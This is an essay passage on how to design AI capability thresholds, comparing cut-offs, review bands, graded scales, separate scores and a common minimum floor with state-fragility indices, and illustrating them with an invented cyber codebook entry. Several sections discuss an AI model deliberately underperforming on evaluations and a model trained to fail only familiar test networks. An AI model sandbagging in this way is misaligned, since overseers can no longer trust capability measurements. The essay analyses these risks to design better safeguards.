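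The weakness is that scores depend partly on luck. A model with a long-run success rate of 22 percent would still reach 25 successes in about one in four tests, and a model with a rate of 28 percent would fall short in about one in five.

These errors matter more when crossing the threshold has severe consequences. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's policy before February 2026 as a "binary trigger" that could have required the company to stop training a model. Anthropic has since replaced it with more flexible responses. People are also tempted to avoid applying a rule when its only consequence is drastic, as happened with the coup clause.

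### A cut-off with a review band

Suppose reviewers individually examine every model with 15 to 34 successes, and the score alone decides all other cases. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 25 percent cut-off would fall in that range about 98 percent of the time, so luck would rarely decide its case.

Reviewing cases in the band takes more work and involves more discretion. The State Failure Task Force reviewed about 15 percent of its cases this way. The share could be higher for AI, because each new model tends to be only somewhat more capable than the last, so several in a row might fall in the band.

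Anthropic's May 2025 policy, with its "sufficiently far away" test, came closest to this design. When a model's status was in doubt, Anthropic would strengthen the model's safeguards while running a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones.

### A graded scale

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published its first report on fragile states in 2005. It has since moved away from what many considered a "politically insensitive and binary label" (OECD, 2025) and now treats every country as fragile to some degree. It scores them on a single scale, where lower scores are worse. *Research and methodology* puts the threshold for high fragility at −1.18 and for extreme fragility at −2.7. Of the 177 countries and territories scored for 2025, 43 were in the high category and 18 in the extreme one.

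Grades make each misclassification less serious, because neighbouring grades call for similar responses. But every extra line between grades creates more borderline cases. The OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) reports that ten countries changed category in that edition. One was Libya, which had narrowly avoided the extreme category in 2022. Benin, Malawi and Timor-Leste tend to be close to the line between high fragility and the category below it.

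The OECD sets its thresholds at natural breaks, which are gaps in the data where few countries fall. This keeps the number of borderline cases down, but the breaks can shift slightly between editions, so a country could change category even if its own situation has not changed.

Google DeepMind has come closest to this design. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels below its main thresholds, though only in certain domains. A company that uses a graded scale has to define and test every grade, and it may be tempted to choose the lower grade whenever a model is borderline.

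### Separate scores

In *State Fragility* (2012), Grävingholt, Ziaja and Kreibaum share Call's objection to single rankings such as the 2010 Failed States Index, which put Haiti close to nuclear-armed North Korea. They therefore score a state's authority, capacity and legitimacy separately, an approach they also set out in their 2015 article *Disaggregating state fragility*.

A state's score for each of the three functions is its worst result on that function's indicators. A government with few refugees and little political violence may be good at non-violent repression, so severe censorship should be enough for a low legitimacy score. A mistake that makes a state look better cannot raise its score for a function unless it affects every indicator of that function.

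The same rule for AI would count a model's most alarming result from any test. A model that deliberately underperformed on one test would gain nothing unless it underperformed on the others too. The drawback is more false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless models, at least one test would flag about 23 percent of them.

A single total can hide a severe problem in one area. The OECD rates Ukraine's security fragility as severe because of Russia's invasion, but its overall fragility as only medium to low, because the country is resilient in other respects. The OECD calculates the total with a statistical method that weights measures by how they vary together across countries, not by how much each one matters. However, it also publishes separate ratings for six dimensions.

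Separate scores are harder to turn into decisions. Grävingholt and colleagues used a statistical model to sort 163 countries into seven groups. They assigned a country only if its most likely group was at least three times as probable as all the others combined, which left 18 countries without a group. A developer with a similarly borderline model would still have to decide what to do with it.

The groups have also changed as the data changed. A later version had six, and *Constellations of State Fragility v2.0* (Ziaja and Grävingholt, 2022) has eight. In that version, Somalia stays in the same group from 2005 to 2020, while Haiti changes group six times between 2005 and 2014. A developer that tied its safeguards to such groups might have to keep rebuilding those safeguards for a borderline model.

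Separate scores don't eliminate arbitrary lines either. Tikuisis and Carment split two overlapping groups of countries at a score of 4.6, which moved Brazil and Kuwait into the better group.

No leading AI company has adopted this design in full, but most have separate thresholds for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and crossing any one is enough. Within cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues propose tracking complete attacks separately from the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, because these abilities improve at different rates. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a broader proposal for a safe operating limit based on capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Society, governance and ethics would be much harder to score than attacks on a simulated network.

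The table shows what each design would do with two models that differ by four successes.

| Design | 22 successes | 26 successes | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 25 | No safeguards | Full safeguards | xAI, August 2025 |
| Cut-off at 25, with review from 15 to 34 | Individual review | Individual review | Anthropic, May 2025 |
| Grades starting at 10, 25 and 50 | First-grade safeguards | Second-grade safeguards | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
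| Separate scores, with a cut-off of 25 for this one | No safeguards, unless another score is over its own line | Safeguards against network attacks | The cyber proposal by Anterola and colleagues |

### A common minimum floor

A company can adopt any of these designs alone, but a competitor may choose a looser one. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure". Every company would test its models in the same way and respond at the same minimum level, though any company could be stricter.

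Their proposal is most developed for cybersecurity, where a model would reach the floor if it could complete the simulated network attack at all. They fix the computing budget because raising it tenfold improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the floor was at a natural break in the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have reached it in April 2026.

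The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky success is not enough. This does not work, because the lower end of the type of interval it uses is above zero after even one success. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 percent. If the lower end had to be above 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten, and GPT-5.5, which had two, would not have reached the floor.

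A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time can also fail every attempt by chance. The probability of this is about 35 percent with ten attempts, but only 4 percent with thirty. Running more attempts would help more than the confidence interval does.

For biology, the proposal only specifies a calculation, because the expert estimates needed to run it do not yet exist. The floor would apply if the model raised the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios. Most of the increase would also have to come from the practical steps that now stop most people.

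For automated AI research, the floor is the least demanding of the companies' thresholds, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration for three months. This floor may be too low, though the pace calculated for Mythos Preview was only about half of what it requires.

The floor can also miss an acceleration that produces more extra progress than the one it is meant to catch. A company that moved at four times its normal pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the floor, while one that moved at five times its normal pace for three months would reach it after gaining only one. A rule based on the amount of extra progress, such as one additional year's worth within any twelve months, would cover both cases.

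A low floor could also give companies an excuse to relax their standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead companies to weaken their standards together.

A low floor that every company accepts may be better than none, and the proposed cyber floor is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold. But Anterola and colleagues based the cyber floor on test results. If they had based it on the least demanding company policy, as they did elsewhere, there would be no cyber floor.

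Companies would do better to start from the strongest existing practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the best of the twelve companies 34 percent, but calculated that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score 54 percent. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks considerably without inventing anything new. Somebody would still have to enforce the higher standard, since SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

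### A sample codebook entry

Even careful codebooks can be inconsistent about borderline cases. One OECD page classes a country that scores exactly −1.18 as highly fragile, while the OECD's *Methodological notes* (2025) require a score below −1.18. Ziaja and Grävingholt put uncertain classifications in brackets, but the cutoff in their text is a probability below 0.9, while the cutoff in their tables is an uncertainty above 0.2. A country with a probability of 0.85 gets brackets under the first rule but not the second. An AI company would have a strong interest in finding such gaps if crossing a threshold meant delaying a product.

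The following entry is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and no company or government uses it.

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | After one instruction, the model can take control of a medium-sized company's defended network without human help |
| Indicators | A: successful takeovers in 100 attempts, 20 on each of five simulated networks. B: working attacks on 200 known software flaws. The more alarming result counts |
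| Baseline | Attack software available on 1 January 2025, without an AI model: 5 takeovers and 20 working attacks. These figures stay fixed |
| Cut-off | 20 takeovers above the baseline (25), or 80 working attacks above it (100) |
| Review band | 15 to 34 takeovers, or 80 to 119 working attacks |
| Independent coders | Five, working separately, with no financial interest in the developer. Each first rates ten descriptions of invented models, then estimates the probability that the real one meets the definition. The model is over the threshold if the median is 10 percent or more |
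| Missing evidence | A missing result counts as inside the review band. If both are missing, the model is over the threshold |
| Default during a dispute | Safeguards apply: access for vetted users only, and stronger security for the model's weights |
| Deadline | The developer completes the tests within 14 days of first using the model internally, and before any release. Coders then have 21 days. If they miss the deadline, the model counts as over the threshold for 90 days, followed by a new review |
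| Revision | Only an outside standards body may change the entry. It may tighten the rule immediately, but must wait 90 days to loosen it and may not loosen it for a model under review. It publishes both wordings and applies both to the last ten cases |

The 10 percent figure follows from the cost-ratio rule if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The deadline is there because the coup clause had none.

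The rule on missing evidence is deliberately stricter than the rules used for countries. The OECD includes a country if it has data for at least 70 percent of the 56 indicators, and fills the gaps using the 15 most similar countries. That is reasonable for a ranking, but doing the same for a new AI model would assume that it resembles older ones, which is what the test is meant to check.

### Two invented models

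A model called Alder achieves 61 takeovers and 150 working attacks. Both results are above the review band, so the safeguards apply immediately and no coders are needed.

A second model, Birch, achieves 22 takeovers and 70 working attacks. The number of takeovers is inside the band, although the number of attacks is below it, so the safeguards apply while five coders examine the records. They find that 18 of the 22 takeovers were on two networks with similar weaknesses, which suggests a narrow ability. But Birch often failed because it ran out of computing budget, so it might do better with a larger one. The coders put the probability that Birch meets the definition at 4, 8, 15, 20 and 40 percent.

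The median is 15 percent, so Birch is over the threshold. All five coders think it probably does not meet the definition, so they would have cleared it in a yes-or-no vote. Asking for probabilities leads to the opposite decision, because a 15 percent chance of a serious danger is enough to justify the safeguards. If the standards body thought a miss was only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 20 percent and Birch would be cleared.

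The review band stops luck in the test from deciding the case, but the outcome can still depend on one person's estimate. If the coder who answered 15 percent had answered 9, the median would have been 9 and Birch would have passed. Publishing all five estimates would at least let outsiders see how close the decision was.

### Training to the test

A developer might train its model to do badly on the indicators. This is acceptable if the training removes the ability, but dangerous if it only lowers the score.

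Suppose a developer knows three of the five networks from earlier tests and trains a model to fail on them. The model succeeds in none of its 60 attempts on those three but in 14 of its 40 attempts on the two new ones. Its total of 14 is just below the review band, so it passes if its score on the software flaws is also low, even though it took over the unfamiliar networks in 35 percent of its attempts.

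The best reply is to amend the entry so that independent evaluators run the tests, keep the networks secret and replace some of them each time. Any model that does much better on new networks than on old ones should go to review. This would catch a model trained to do badly on particular tests, but not one that recognises every test and deliberately underperforms.

Anterola and colleagues mention that a company could also game a threshold by delaying a release so that its measured pace of progress stays below their floor for AI research. The sample entry makes delay less useful because the deadline for testing runs from the model's first internal use.

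### Dangers that the rule does not mention

A precise rule covers only the abilities it names. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite doing badly on general tests, so a rule limited to the strongest general-purpose models could miss it.

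Vaguer wording would not help much, because a threshold for "significant" help with cyberattacks is no more likely than the sample entry to cover a danger unrelated to cyberattacks.

A better rule would let people add caution but not remove it. Any coder, or a set number of the developer's employees, could send a model to review for a reason the entry does not mention, but nobody could use such a reason to clear a model that is over the cut-off. Some of these reviews would be unnecessary, but the developer would usually face no more than three weeks of restricted access for each. Companies would also have to search for new dangers, since people can't request a review of a problem they haven't noticed.

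### Keeping up with fast progress

Detailed procedures take time, and AI companies sometimes release frontier models less than three months apart. Under the sample entry, coders would have to decide within 35 days of a model's first internal use. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would grow by about 23 percent in that time, or about 52 percent if the pace doubled. Both increases are small compared with the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy.

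The safeguards also apply during the review, so delay mostly hurts the developer and gives it a good reason to supply evidence quickly.

Keeping the tests up to date is harder. The OECD revises its fragility framework every two years, but an AI test could become useless within a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses.

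After Freedom House discontinued its press freedom ratings in 2017, Ziaja and Grävingholt switched to V-Dem's measure of censorship. They compared the two measures for 2005 to 2016 and found a correlation of 0.88. A standards body could likewise run an old and a new AI test on the same models before the old one becomes too easy.

Developers can change their rules quickly. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Because a developer could also use a quick change to escape a rule, the sample entry allows immediate changes only when they make the rule stricter.
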